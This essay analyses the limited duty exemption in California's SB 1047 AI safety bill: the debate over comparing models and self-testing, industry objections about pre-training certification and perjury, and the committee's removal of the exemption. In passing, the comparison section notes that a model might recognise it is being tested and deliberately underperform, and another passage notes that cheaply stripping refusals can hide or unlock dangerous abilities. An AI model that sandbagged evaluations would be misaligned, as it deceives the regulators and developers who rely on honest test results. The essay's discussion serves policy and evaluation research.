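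Both men saw a downside to the prohibition. Mowshowitz conceded that it might eventually cap the capabilities of open models at some level above GPT-4, while closed models might be able to go further because their developers can monitor users and cut them off. He also conceded that releasing some hazardous models might do more good than harm, and the bill did not weigh benefits against harms in a way that would allow their release. Greenblatt thought the prohibition was reasonable because nobody can take back published weights, but he did not find the question clear-cut and would have been more comfortable with the prohibition if the bill had set a higher threshold for hazardous capability.

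Greenblatt's point about irreversibility also counts against the exemption, because the bill's remedies for a mistaken exemption could not recall published weights. The bill should have required more confidence to exempt a model for open release than for closed release, but it set the same standard for both.

### Comparisons, poor tests and shared errors

When the bill first appeared, Mowshowitz listed several ways the comparison with a stronger model could go wrong. A developer might deliberately lower its model's scores, for example by leaving relevant material out of the training data. The earlier model might have been trained to do well on benchmarks, so that a more capable successor could easily score lower. A model might recognise that it was being tested and underperform. The forecast might be wrong, or the benchmarks might not measure anything that mattered for safety. All of these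 errors would exempt models that should not be exempt. Greenblatt worried about the opposite error, that a harmless model could lose its exemption because benchmarks are noisy. Relaxing the rule to prevent this would have made the errors Mowshowitz described more likely.

General capability, like size, is a poor guide to danger because a dangerous ability may involve only a few tasks. A model trained heavily on virology could be worse than an exempt model at mathematics, programming and law, but better at helping someone make a pathogen. The comparison rule replaced size with general capability, which was probably a better measure but had the same kind of flaw. Testing after training avoided this flaw because the developer looked directly for dangerous abilities. The targeting argument therefore supports exemption by testing more strongly than exemption by comparison, while the shared-cost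 argument supports only exemption by comparison.

Testing had its own weakness, because the developer both ran the tests and benefited from the result. A company that missed a dangerous capability through poor testing would escape most of the duties it would have kept had it tested well. Greenblatt worried that developers would "get away with claiming exemptions while doing a bad job". He thought liability would help, because developers could cite a sound process in their defence and would be easier to sue if they knew their tests were poor. But Mowshowitz expected civil judgments to be hard to win, because the bill protected developers who made good-faith errors, and he expected criminal cases to be even rarer. If he was right, the penalties would deter careless testing less than they appeared to.

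The Future of Life Institute, another supporter of the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" on safety protocols. It wanted developers to be audited by the Frontier Model Division or by independent auditors certified by the division. Either change would have addressed much of the problem with self-testing while keeping the exemption, because an auditor could have checked the tests of the few developers at the frontier before other developers relied on those tests.

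The need for such a check was greatest where several exemptions depended on one certificate. Suppose that three developers build similar models with the same dangerous capability, and that each developer's tests have a 10 percent chance of missing it. If all three test separately and their errors are independent, there is a 0.1 percent chance that nobody finds it. If two of them rely on the first developer's exemption instead, the chance is 10 percent. Developers use similar tests, so their errors would not be independent, and separate testing would add less protection than this suggests. But relying on another developer's exemption would still lose some protection, because it saves money by skipping the tests that would have provided it. Greenblatt himself asked what would happen to the second developer if a court overturned the first one's exemption, a case for which the bill had no procedure.

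### Greenblatt's conditions and his view of the removal

Greenblatt's support for SB 1047 depended on the exemption working in practice. He wanted developers to be able to claim it easily for a model they had tested reasonably well and that was unlikely to have a hazardous capability, even with fairly cheap improvements over the following two years. He would have opposed the bill if he had expected successful challenges to exemptions for models like GPT-4, whose dangers he thought developers could rule out fairly well. He doubted that the rule on post-training modifications would make enforcement too strict, but wanted it narrowed if it did. He also thought that better capability tests should appeal to both sides of the debate, since they would let regulators leave more of the harmless models alone.

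His other conditions concerned AI policy more generally. He believed that future AI systems posed a substantial risk of catastrophe unless developers took potentially costly countermeasures, and that the bill would directly disadvantage democratic countries only where there was a reasonable case that costly safeguards were necessary. Someone who rejected the first belief could agree with everything he said about the exemption and still oppose SB 1047.

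After the Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, Greenblatt wrote that the change probably made compliance notably more expensive without, as far as he could tell, improving safety. He did not think it made the bill unworkable, because a developer could still argue that its model was safe because it was not capable enough to be dangerous. But developers could no longer claim an exemption before training on the ground that a model was behind the frontier, and he expected this to raise costs substantially for some of them. He became less certain that the bill was good, but still thought it would probably do more good than harm.

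The amendments described by the Assembly committee's staff support his point about cost. A developer that could previously have qualified for the exemption by comparison would have to meet the security, shutdown and protocol requirements before training. Before using or releasing the model, it would have to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. It would also have to certify its compliance every year and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor.

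It is less clear how much all this would have cost. Mowshowitz had argued that most of the bill's costs would come from security practices that companies should have had anyway. To the extent that he was right, the exemption was worth less to a responsible developer. He regretted the misrepresentation of the exemption but still supported the bill without it. In *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), he called the August version by far the best light-touch bill that anyone was going to get.

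Greenblatt's claim that removing the exemption did not improve safety holds for models that are harmless. Whether it holds overall depends on how often developers would have exempted dangerous models by mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that the full duties cost $3 million more per model than an exemption, and that they would have a 10 percent chance of preventing $500 million of damage from a model exempted by mistake. The duties would then save an average of $50 million per mistaken exemption, so imposing them on every model would pay off if more than 6 percent of exemptions were mistaken. If only 1 percent were mistaken, the duties would cost six times as much as they saved. A chance of mass casualties would lower the break-even point considerably, but any defence of the exemption has to assume that mistakes would be rare.

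## The industry case that no developer could safely certify

Greenblatt and Mowshowitz assumed that a careful developer could usually tell whether its model qualified for the exemption. But the bill's opponents in industry argued that a developer could not learn a model's capabilities in time, could not rule out everything other people might later do with the model, and would risk prison by signing a certificate anyway. The largest group of opponents wrote to legislators as a coalition under the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which included the technology lobbying group TechNet. Chamber of Progress, venture capital firms, start-ups and open-source AI advocates made similar objections in separate letters.

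### The catch-22

The coalition's best-known argument was that a developer needed a positive safety determination before training a model but had to train the model to make that determination. In a letter of March 26, 2024, CalChamber (2024) and seven other associations called this a "perpetual catch-22". Chamber of Progress (2024) had reached much the same conclusion on March 11. It complained that developers had to act before "the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable" and suspected that the bill's real aim was to halt the development of covered models.

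The argument fails because, as Senate Judiciary Committee staff replied, the bill did not require developers to make the determination before training. A developer could train a model without one after taking the precautions listed in the bill, and then had to test the trained model to see whether it qualified.

The coalition also ignored the one way to qualify for the exemption before training, a comparison with a harmless model, which required a forecast but no tests of the new model. But a company planning the most capable model yet would have had no stronger harmless model to compare it with, so the coalition was right about such companies. The committee's staff agreed that most developers would have to begin training without a determination, and disagreed with the coalition only about whether the bill allowed them to.

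By May the coalition had changed its argument. Wiener had made the determination optional and renamed it. In a May 8 letter published by the software trade group SIIA (2024), ten associations called his revision "a distinction without a difference", reasoning that a developer without the new exemption would face exactly the same requirements as one that could not make the old determination. This was largely true, but it undermines what they had written in March. The new version plainly let developers train without an exemption, so if the two versions worked the same way, the old one had let them train without a determination.

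The catch-22 does not appear in the May letter, but it returned, reworded to fit the new text, in a June letter from CalChamber. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that letter when they proposed removing the exemption.

The exemption was optional and required nothing of developers that did not claim it, but other opponents described it as a duty. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of think tanks that included the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) wrote that it "would require developers to guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models for various harmful purposes.

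Some of this criticism continued after the Assembly committee removed the exemption. On August 6, seven weeks after the removal, Engine (2024), a group that lobbies for start-ups, wrote that certifying a model's safety before training would be "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst". On August 9, CalChamber (2024) was still telling its members that the bill required a positive safety determination before training. By August 23, CalChamber's coalition had acknowledged, in a letter on the website of one of its members, CCIA (2024), that recent amendments had "touched on" the timing of training and the penalty of perjury, but it said that they left most of its concerns unanswered.

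### What a developer still had to predict

The timing objection still holds in a narrower form. Under the June 5 text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a developer without an exemption could train its model, but first had to make several judgements about a model that did not yet exist. Its security had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including theft by attackers with the resources of a state. The developer also had to judge whether its safety and security protocol gave reasonable assurance and whether an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. If such a risk remained, it could not start training.

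All of these judgements depend on how dangerous the model turns out to be. Security that is adequate for a harmless model may be badly inadequate for one that can help someone make a pathogen, and the developer has to pay for security before knowing which kind of model it will have.

But the bill let a developer rely on safeguards, so it could prepare for the worst plausible result without predicting its model's capabilities exactly. It could keep the weights on isolated machines, let only a few employees use the model, and release nothing until the tests were complete. If the model then proved harmless, the developer would have spent more than it needed to, so for most developers the remaining objection is cost.

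For a few developers the problem might have been more serious. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its next model could help a small group cause mass casualties, and knows that it could not stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. It cannot afford to prepare for the worst case. Whether it may train the model depends on whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, but it can't find out how dangerous the model is without training it, so the catch-22 is real. But the drafters clearly intended the bill to stop some training runs, probably of this sort.

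Engine's complaint in August makes more sense as a criticism of these duties than of the exemption. The Assembly committee's amendments still required developers, before training, to write a protocol giving reasonable assurance that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### Proving a negative

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because another prompt, another tool or a little more training might have brought the ability out. The exemption made this problem harder by counting abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The coalition objected in March that developers would have to certify a model as safe from any possible hazard "even if someone removes all the protections". It also asked how close to a hazardous capability was too close and what made a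 margin for safety reasonable, neither of which the bill ever defined.

Opponents often treated two complaints as one, the first about how people might use a model and the second about how they might modify it. The complaint about uses is weaker, because a developer claiming the exemption had to consider only very large harms that a covered model would make significantly easier to cause. Chamber of Progress believed that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm". The start-up investor Y Combinator wrote that developers "often cannot predict all possible applications of their models", in a letter quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

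Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page, repeats an example by Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. A skilled hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email, sends it to staff at a wastewater plant to steal their passwords, and attacks the plant with his own malicious code. Ball thought the model's developer might face an investigation for perjury. But the chatbot's help with the email would not have been a hazardous capability, because a fluent friend or a much smaller model could have written the same message. The attack would also have had to cause at least $500 million in damage. This argument is weaker for the last category on the bill's list, other threats of "comparable severity", because developers had to work out for themselves what belonged in it.

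The complaint about modifications is much stronger. Even the Assembly committee's staff, who described the bill's requirements as "not onerous", doubted whether a developer could answer for other people's fine-tuning, writing that it was "not clear that this is possible". Under the staff's proposed amendments, the original developer would have remained responsible for a modified copy until someone had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, nearly a third of what it took to train the smallest covered model.

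The staff supported their doubt with two figures. According to leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text. OpenAI also reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff converted to roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the original training text. The June 5 text set its limit at 25 percent of the original computing power. If computing power is proportional to the amount of text, someone could have fine-tuned a model like GPT-4 on more than 3 trillion tokens, about 16 million times as many as it takes to begin changing its behaviour, and the result would still have counted as a derivative.

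Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without giving it a new dangerous ability, and most fine-tuning has nothing to do with weapons. Still, a developer could test only a tiny fraction of the modifications possible within that limit. It would have had to test the most threatening ones and extrapolate to the rest.

### The reply of June 5

Wiener responded on June 5 by changing "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "provide reasonable assurance", both for test results and for the exemption itself.

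The difference matters most to a developer with a small remaining doubt. Suppose that after thorough testing it estimates a 2 percent chance that some modification would give its model a hazardous capability. Under the April wording, a prosecutor could have argued that the developer had not excluded the possibility. The developer would have replied that it had *reasonably* excluded it, and nobody could be sure which reading a court would prefer. Under the June wording, the developer could have admitted the doubt and still claimed the exemption if 98 percent confidence amounted to reasonable assurance, which it very probably would have. But the bill gave no figure, so a developer with a 10 percent doubt would have been much less sure that it qualified.

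The amendments answered the complaint that the bill demanded proof. They did much less to limit how many modifications a developer had to consider, and they could not improve the available tests. In a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, House Science Committee Democrats called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations on which SB 1047 relied "significantly underdeveloped". If they were right, some developers with harmless models might have been unable to honestly give even reasonable assurance.

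Some opponents ignored the new standard. Chamber of Progress wrote on its campaign page that developers of a covered model "must affirm" that it "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. The second quotation comes from the June text, but Chamber of Progress left out the words just before it, "provide reasonable assurance". It also presented an optional claim as compulsory.

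### Perjury and honest mistakes

A developer that claimed the exemption had to certify it under penalty of perjury, and critics made this their most alarming argument. Y Combinator's letter, which about 140 start-ups signed, warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told its readers that developers could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the Frontier Model Division. In August, NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's trade association, listed the same danger among the bill's "excessively harsh penalties".

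California law defines perjury more narrowly than Y Combinator implied. A conviction can lead to up to four years in prison, as Chamber of Progress pointed out. But the central requirement, which Brookings quotes, is that a person "willfully" stated that information was true while knowing it was false.

A developer claiming the exemption before training had to certify the basis for its determination, such as which model it had used for comparison and why it expected its own to be weaker. If the finished model proved stronger than expected, an honest account of the developer's reasons would still have been true. A customer's later misuse of the model could not have made the certificate perjury either. Wiener made this argument in his July 2024 *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Brookings quotes him as writing that good-faith mistakes, harms resulting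 from a model and incorrect predictions about its performance "are not perjury".

In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz of warning about criminal liability without mentioning that it applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. The firm's warning about misrepresentation was still closer to the law than Y Combinator's claim, because a deliberate misrepresentation could have been perjury, while a failure to anticipate misuse could not.

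The reassurance from Brookings is slightly too simple, because section 125 of the California Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement the person knows to be false. An executive who flatly certified that a model had no hazardous capability, without knowing whether it did, might therefore have been in trouble even if there was no evidence that the model was dangerous. The obvious precaution was to describe what the developer had compared or tested, what it had concluded and how much doubt remained. The June 5 wording allowed for this, because reasonable assurance is compatible with some doubt. The April wording made it riskier, because a developer that recorded its doubts might have seemed to admit that it had not excluded the possibility of a hazardous capability.

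The threat of a perjury charge could still have deterred some people from signing truthful certificates. Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove, but it also reports warnings that an ambitious prosecutor might use the law as a weapon. An employee who signed would have taken on a small personal risk of prosecution, while the savings went to the company. The penalty might have discouraged honest developers more than dishonest ones, since a scrupulous engineer who understood the limits of capability testing would probably have worried more about prosecution than a colleague who was willing to lie and doubted that anyone could prove it.

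It also gave the person signing a reason not to examine test results too closely, because someone who has never seen a bad result cannot knowingly conceal it. Section 125 and the bill's rule that a developer could not rely on an unreasonable exemption each reduced this incentive without removing it entirely.

But giving up the exemption would not have removed the threat of perjury charges. A developer without the exemption had to certify its test results and then its compliance every year, also under penalty of perjury, while one that qualified by comparison had to certify its determination only once. Until legislators removed the penalty in August, fear of perjury was a reason to avoid training covered models or to word certificates carefully, but hardly a reason to choose the full duties over the exemption.

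### Why the burden fell hardest on open-source developers

The coalition argued that developers would hesitate to publish their models if they might be liable for later uses "over which they have no control". Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes a letter in which a group of start-ups made the same point and feared that companies such as Meta would stop releasing open models to reduce their liability. Few start-ups could have afforded to train a covered model. They wanted to build on other companies' models, which, as Engine explained, spares them the most expensive part of development and lets them concentrate on fine-tuning.

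The difficulty of proving that a model lacked a hazardous capability was a bigger problem for open developers than for closed ones, although the exemption treated both alike on paper. Both had to allow for modifications by outside experts, even though a closed developer could prevent outsiders from fine-tuning its model. If they could not rule out a hazardous capability, only the closed developer could rely on its safeguards instead. According to Brookings, removing the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 took less than $2.50 and 45 minutes' work. An open developer in this position could therefore have released its model only with an exemption, which it could not honestly claim.

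Companies that license models to selected customers had a milder version of the problem. The law firm Foley (2024), writing about the July text, advised them to take precautions to prevent licensees from retraining a model to give it hazardous capabilities. Such a company can write the restriction into a contract, check whether the customer is complying and end the contract if it isn't. A developer that releases its model openly can put the same restriction in a public licence, but it does not know who has downloaded the model or what they have done with it.

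In September, CCIA (2024) and the coalition's other signatories asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. They compared a model's developer to an engine maker and objected to holding the maker "automatically liable" for a dangerous product that somebody else had built around a sound engine. Liability under SB 1047 was not automatic, since the bill required reasonable precautions, not a guarantee. The comparison also fits some modifications much better than others. It fits when someone spends $20 million training an open model in virology, because that person creates most of the resulting danger. But if a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen after someone spends $2.50 removing its refusals, the original developer had already built the dangerous part.

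The drafters tried to separate these cases on June 5. Brookings, although generally critical of the bill's opponents, concedes that the May version was flawed because someone could alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking over the liability for it. The new 25 percent limit allowed about $25 million of fine-tuning on a model that had just reached the $100 million threshold. This addressed the fear of endless responsibility but still left room for a lot of modification. An outsider could have spent the whole $20 million in the example above on virology, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable steps in advance to prevent the resulting model from causing a critical harm.

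Other open-source objections were weaker. The coalition claimed that developers would have to monitor all downstream uses to report safety incidents, but the June 5 text covered derivative versions only if they were in the developer's custody, control or possession. The requirement to be able to shut a model down likewise excluded copies obtained under a standard licence without individual negotiation or approval. CalChamber reasonably complained that an earlier version of this exclusion was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and according to Brookings, the June 20 replacement was ambiguous too. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University criticised the shutdown requirement as fatal to open-source AI. The final amendments expressly limited the requirement to models under the developer's control.

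According to Pirate Wires, a16z (2024) argued in a 14-page letter of August 2 that the bill favoured closed models over open ones. The think tanks made this claim more carefully in their letter. They accepted that SB 1047 would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. With a working exemption, this phasing out would have happened only as the leading models acquired hazardous capabilities, and developers could have kept publishing harmless models of any size. It would have happened sooner if developers could not show that their harmless models were harmless.

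## The Assembly committee's case that no covered model should be exempt

On June 18, 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved amendments that abolished the limited duty exemption and gave every developer of a covered model the same safety duties. Its chair was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat and former regulatory lawyer. The committee's staff gave two reasons in their analysis for the hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The first was the industry coalition's complaint that developers could not honestly get the exemption because they had to assess a model before it existed. The second was the staff's own objection that a bill based on the risk of very large models should not fully exempt some of them.

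### The amendments and the vote

The staff proposed removing the exemption as part of a rewrite of the whole bill. Their amendments also required outside audits from 2028, let the Frontier Model Division change the computing threshold starting in 2027, and replaced the language about hazardous capabilities with language about the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Legislators had little time to study the changes. Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, said people outside his office had still been trying to understand the amendments the day before. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the timetable.

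CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), mentions the exemption only once. Senator Wiener opened by accepting the committee's amendments, "including the removal of limited duty exemption", and referred members to the analysis for details. He gave no reason for the removal. Members asked instead about liability, the cost of testing and whether the state should wait for evidence of harm.

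Wiener needed the committee's approval to advance the bill, so he may have accepted the exemption's removal without agreeing with the staff's reasons. He had relaxed the exemption's standard to reasonable assurance just 13 days earlier, so he probably was not planning to drop it then.

Bauer-Kahan said the committee wanted a clear bill that people could follow. She was speaking about the amendments in general, but her concern also applied to the exemption, which relied on a circular definition and a cross-reference to benchmarks that were no longer in the bill. The staff didn't mention either fault, and a few lines of redrafting could have fixed both without removing the exemption.

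The committee approved the bill 8–0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) lists Patterson and two other Republicans, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, as not voting. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) records all three as absent, but Patterson and Hoover asked questions at the hearing. Patterson said he was not necessarily going to oppose the bill and wanted more time to hear from the people it would affect. Two days later the full Assembly adopted the amendments and sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024).

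Removing the exemption did not win over the industry coalition. Ronak Daylami, who spoke for the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), called the amendments the most substantial changes to the bill so far and granted that they made its requirements more straightforward. She remained strongly opposed, and her objections still included "impossible pre-training requirements".

### Assessing a model before it exists

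In their analysis, the staff called it confusing that developers had to assess a model before training it, and they quoted CalChamber's catch-22 argument to explain the problem. They wrote that they did not want to repeat what the Senate Judiciary Committee had covered, but they left out the Senate staff's response to CalChamber, which was that a developer could train a model without the exemption if it took the required precautions.

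The Assembly staff also did not discuss exemption by testing, although the definition in the June 5 text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), refers to it. They even reprinted its rules, which begin "Upon completion of the training", among the passages they proposed to delete. The timing objection does not apply to this route, because the model already existed by the time it was tested. If timing had been the only problem, the committee could have deleted the comparison rule and kept the exemption for models that passed their tests.

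The objection has some force against the comparison rule. A developer planning a model weaker than a known harmless one could make a reasonable forecast, so the task was not impossible, but a forecast may be too weak a basis for exempting an untested model from safety duties. The staff could have connected their two reasons with this argument. As written, the reasons conflict, because if developers could never determine that a model qualified, there would have been no exempt models to worry about.

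Developers still had to make predictions under the amendments, because the protocol they wrote before training had to give reasonable assurance about the finished model. The staff deleted the rule against starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained, so the outright prohibition applied only to commercial or public use. A developer worried that its next model might be dangerous would therefore have had slightly more freedom to train it, as long as its protocol could still give the required assurance, while a developer whose next model was clearly weaker than a harmless one would have had less.

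The new wording was also slightly circular, because a developer had to assess a model "before using" it, and nobody can test a model without running it. A court would surely have treated testing as something other than use.

### Size as evidence of risk

The staff argued that the bill was "predicated on the notion" that advanced models above a certain computing threshold are "inherently risky". But they did not believe that every such model was dangerous, which would have made the exemption indefensible. On the previous page of the analysis, they wrote that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". They thought that in five years it might make no sense to test such models rigorously when others had used 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much computing power. They also thought that better data and designs might one day make a model trained with only 10^25 operations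 capable of a critical harm.

A more defensible version of the premise, and one closer to Wiener's view, is that larger models are more likely to be dangerous. This justifies testing every covered model, but it leaves open what should happen to a model that passes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 covered models are dangerous, and that good tests catch 90 of those and never fail a harmless model. Then 910 models pass, of which 10 are dangerous. Judged by size alone, a covered model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. After it passes the tests, the chance is about 1.1 percent. Whether the remaining risk justifies the full duties depends on what they cost and how much harm they would prevent. The risk is well below the 6 percent break-even point in the earlier calculation, which left out mass casualties.

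The size argument therefore works only if the duties were light enough to impose on harmless models too. Elsewhere in the analysis, the staff argued that they were. They called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models costing more than $100 million in computing power, broadly matched national and international guidelines, and included risk assessments that developers already claimed to carry out. Bauer-Kahan added at the hearing that the same companies would have to do significantly more to comply with the European Union's AI Act, but she was reluctant to adopt Wiener's phrase "light touch" and settled on "reasonable".

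Chris Painter, policy director of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), gave the committee the best evidence on cost. METR is a nonprofit that studies how to test models for dangerous capabilities and takes no position on legislation. According to CalMatters' transcript, Painter said that such testing took less than ten weeks for the models then available and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. His estimates support the staff's position on testing. But a developer that wanted an exemption based on tests would have had to pay for them anyway, and Painter gave no estimate for the duties that the exemption removed, such as safeguards and annual certification.

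The staff's phrase "fully exempt" was also too strong, since exempt developers kept some duties, such as reporting certain incidents. This mistake does not defeat their argument, because the exemption did remove the most important duties at the time of release. But since an exemption could leave some duties in place, the committee could have kept a narrower one. For instance, it could have excused the developer of a harmless model from the safeguards and the annual certificate but still required the developer to protect the model from theft.

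Industry took the opposite view of size from the staff. The coalition had repeated in its May letter that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. If it was right, size was poor evidence of danger, and developers of harmless large models needed a way out of the duties. The exemption was the only way out the bill offered for a particular model, yet the coalition had spent months attacking it. Exempt models would not have needed to meet the shutdown requirement, which Daylami criticized at the June hearing as "not a risk-based approach" because it could apply to uses of a model that were not dangerous.

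The committee did provide another way to remove harmless models from the bill's coverage, though the staff did not present it as a replacement for the exemption. From January 1, 2027, the Frontier Model Division would have issued regulations every year to update the computing thresholds, so that the law applied to the models posing the greatest risk. The division would have had to consider how much computing power was used to train models that were reasonably likely to cause a critical harm, and take input from academics, companies and the open-source community. If models trained with 10^26 operations proved harmless, the division could have raised the threshold to 10^27, and the law would no longer have covered models between the two thresholds.

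This had one clear advantage over the exemption, because a public body would have made the decision instead of the company that stood to gain from it. But a threshold cannot distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one of the same size, and developers would have had no relief before 2027. If the division failed to adopt a regulation by then, the old threshold would have stayed in force.

### Self-certification and the safety groups

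The committee's staff are the only documented source, in the analysis or at the hearing, of the argument against exempting some large models. They described the exemption as a way for developers to "self-certify" that their models had no harmful capabilities. Safety advocates might have raised the same objection, but the excerpts the staff quoted from letters by two of the bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, don't mention the exemption. A representative of the Future of Life Institute attended the hearing but only registered support for the bill. The institute had earlier complained about companies "grading their own homework," but that complaint concerned safety protocols, and the institute proposed auditing as the remedy.

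The sponsors' witnesses expressed a more general distrust of the companies. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, told the committee that industry "cannot be blindly trusted to self-regulate", especially when doing so would reduce profits. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action warned that relying on voluntary commitments would put responsible companies at a disadvantage. Both were arguing for a law instead of voluntary commitments, and SB 1047 would have been a law even with the exemption. But Revanur's point also applies to the exemption, because a company that reported a dangerous capability would have had to pay for safeguards and might have been unable to release its model.

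Even without the exemption, a developer would still have tested its own model, decided whether it could cause a critical harm, chosen the safeguards and certified its own compliance. It would have gained less from a reassuring result, because it could no longer use one to avoid the remaining duties. But it would still have had a strong reason to prefer such a result, because it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee was already making outside audits mandatory to check compliance with the duties, and could have used them to check claims to the exemption instead.

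### The duties of a harmless model before and after

For a covered model that really is harmless, the table compares the duties under the June 5 text with those under the amendments proposed in the analysis.

| Duty | June 5, exempt by comparison | June 5, exempt by testing | Committee's amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, shutdown capability and written protocol | No | Until exempt | Yes |
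| Assessment of the finished model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards before release | No | No | Yes, reasonable ones |
| Certification | Once, before training | Once, after testing | Within 30 days of release, then every year |
| Certificate from an accredited auditor | No | No | From 2028 |
| Official guidance | Apply it when comparing | Follow it until exempt | Consider it |
| Report of theft or escape | No | No | If it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm |

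The change would have mattered least to a frontier developer. Alder, which trained the most capable model in the earlier example, would have done much the same work before and during training, then continued with safeguards and yearly certificates after its tests came back clean.

Birch, which planned a $110 million model weaker than Alder's, would have lost much more. It would have had to meet the full duties instead of filing one certificate and starting to train. If assessing the finished model cost $3 million, which is within Painter's range, testing alone would have added 2.7 percent to Birch's computing bill.

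The amendments also required the annual certificate to describe how the signing officer had checked the company's compliance. Even for a harmless model, this would have required an internal review every year.

Two of the changes in the table would have reduced this burden. Developers only had to consider official guidance, whereas the June 5 text had required those without an exemption to implement it. They would also seldom have had to report the theft of a harmless model, because it would seldom have raised the risk of a critical harm. And since the safeguards only had to be reasonable, Birch could have argued that its model needed very few.

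The audits were the largest new duty. The committee's text required developers to conduct audits from the start, including through outside auditors. From January 1, 2028, they also needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division before using or releasing a model. The yearly certification had to include such a certificate too, so a model released in 2026 would have needed one if it was still offered in 2028. These auditors would have certified that a developer was meeting its duties, not that its model was safe. Birch could have failed an audit over a missing part of its protocol even if everyone agreed that its model was harmless.

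## Could dangerous capabilities be ruled out?

The industry coalition argued that no developer could honestly certify that a covered model lacked hazardous capabilities. Greenblatt and Mowshowitz thought that a careful developer usually could, at least for the first generation of covered models. Both sides were writing in 2024 about models that nobody had yet tested. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have published their conclusions about much stronger models, and researchers have run a randomised trial of how much AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The companies' findings suggest that Anthropic could probably have certified that its best model in February 2025 lacked hazardous capabilities, but not its next one in May.

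### What a failed test shows

A model may fail a test for a dangerous ability because the testers did not draw out everything it can do. Poor prompts, too little time or missing tools can weaken this process, which researchers call *elicitation*. Safety training can also hide an ability. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test whatever its abilities, so testers need a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a report on the hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, includes some results from a version that ordinary customers do not get.

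The choice of tasks matters as much as the elicitation. Failure on a task that an attacker could skip, or could easily do without help, is weak evidence of safety. Failure is most convincing on tasks much easier than causing the harm. A model that gets basic virology questions wrong is very unlikely to guide someone through making a virus, so its developer doesn't need to test further. But once models pass the easy tests, the developer needs harder and more realistic ones, which cost more and give less clear results. This had happened at Anthropic by 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's test report for Claude Mythos Preview, the model reached the top of the scale on many tests, so the company had to rely partly on judgement to conclude that catastrophic risks remained low.

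Even a well-chosen test covers only the model as it is when tested, but the June 5 text also counted abilities that outside experts could bring out later.

The researchers also split the four tasks after basic pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

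The participants were not ideal testers. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although judging cell health depends heavily on appearance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and a beginner may not recognise these mistakes. These are at least partly problems of elicitation, and someone with more training might have got much more out of the same models. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone was apparently not enough.

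These weaknesses compound. A developer might be 90 percent confident in each of its elicitation, its choice of tasks and its allowance for modifications. If the three are independent, and the tests work only when all of them hold, the tests would catch a real hazardous capability about 73 percent of the time. A clean result would then lower a developer's initial estimate of a 20 percent chance that the model was hazardous to about 6 percent, and an initial estimate of 2 percent to about half a percent. The same tests could therefore support an honest certificate for a model that nobody expected to be dangerous but leave real doubt about a frontier model.

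### Capabilities that developers could not rule out

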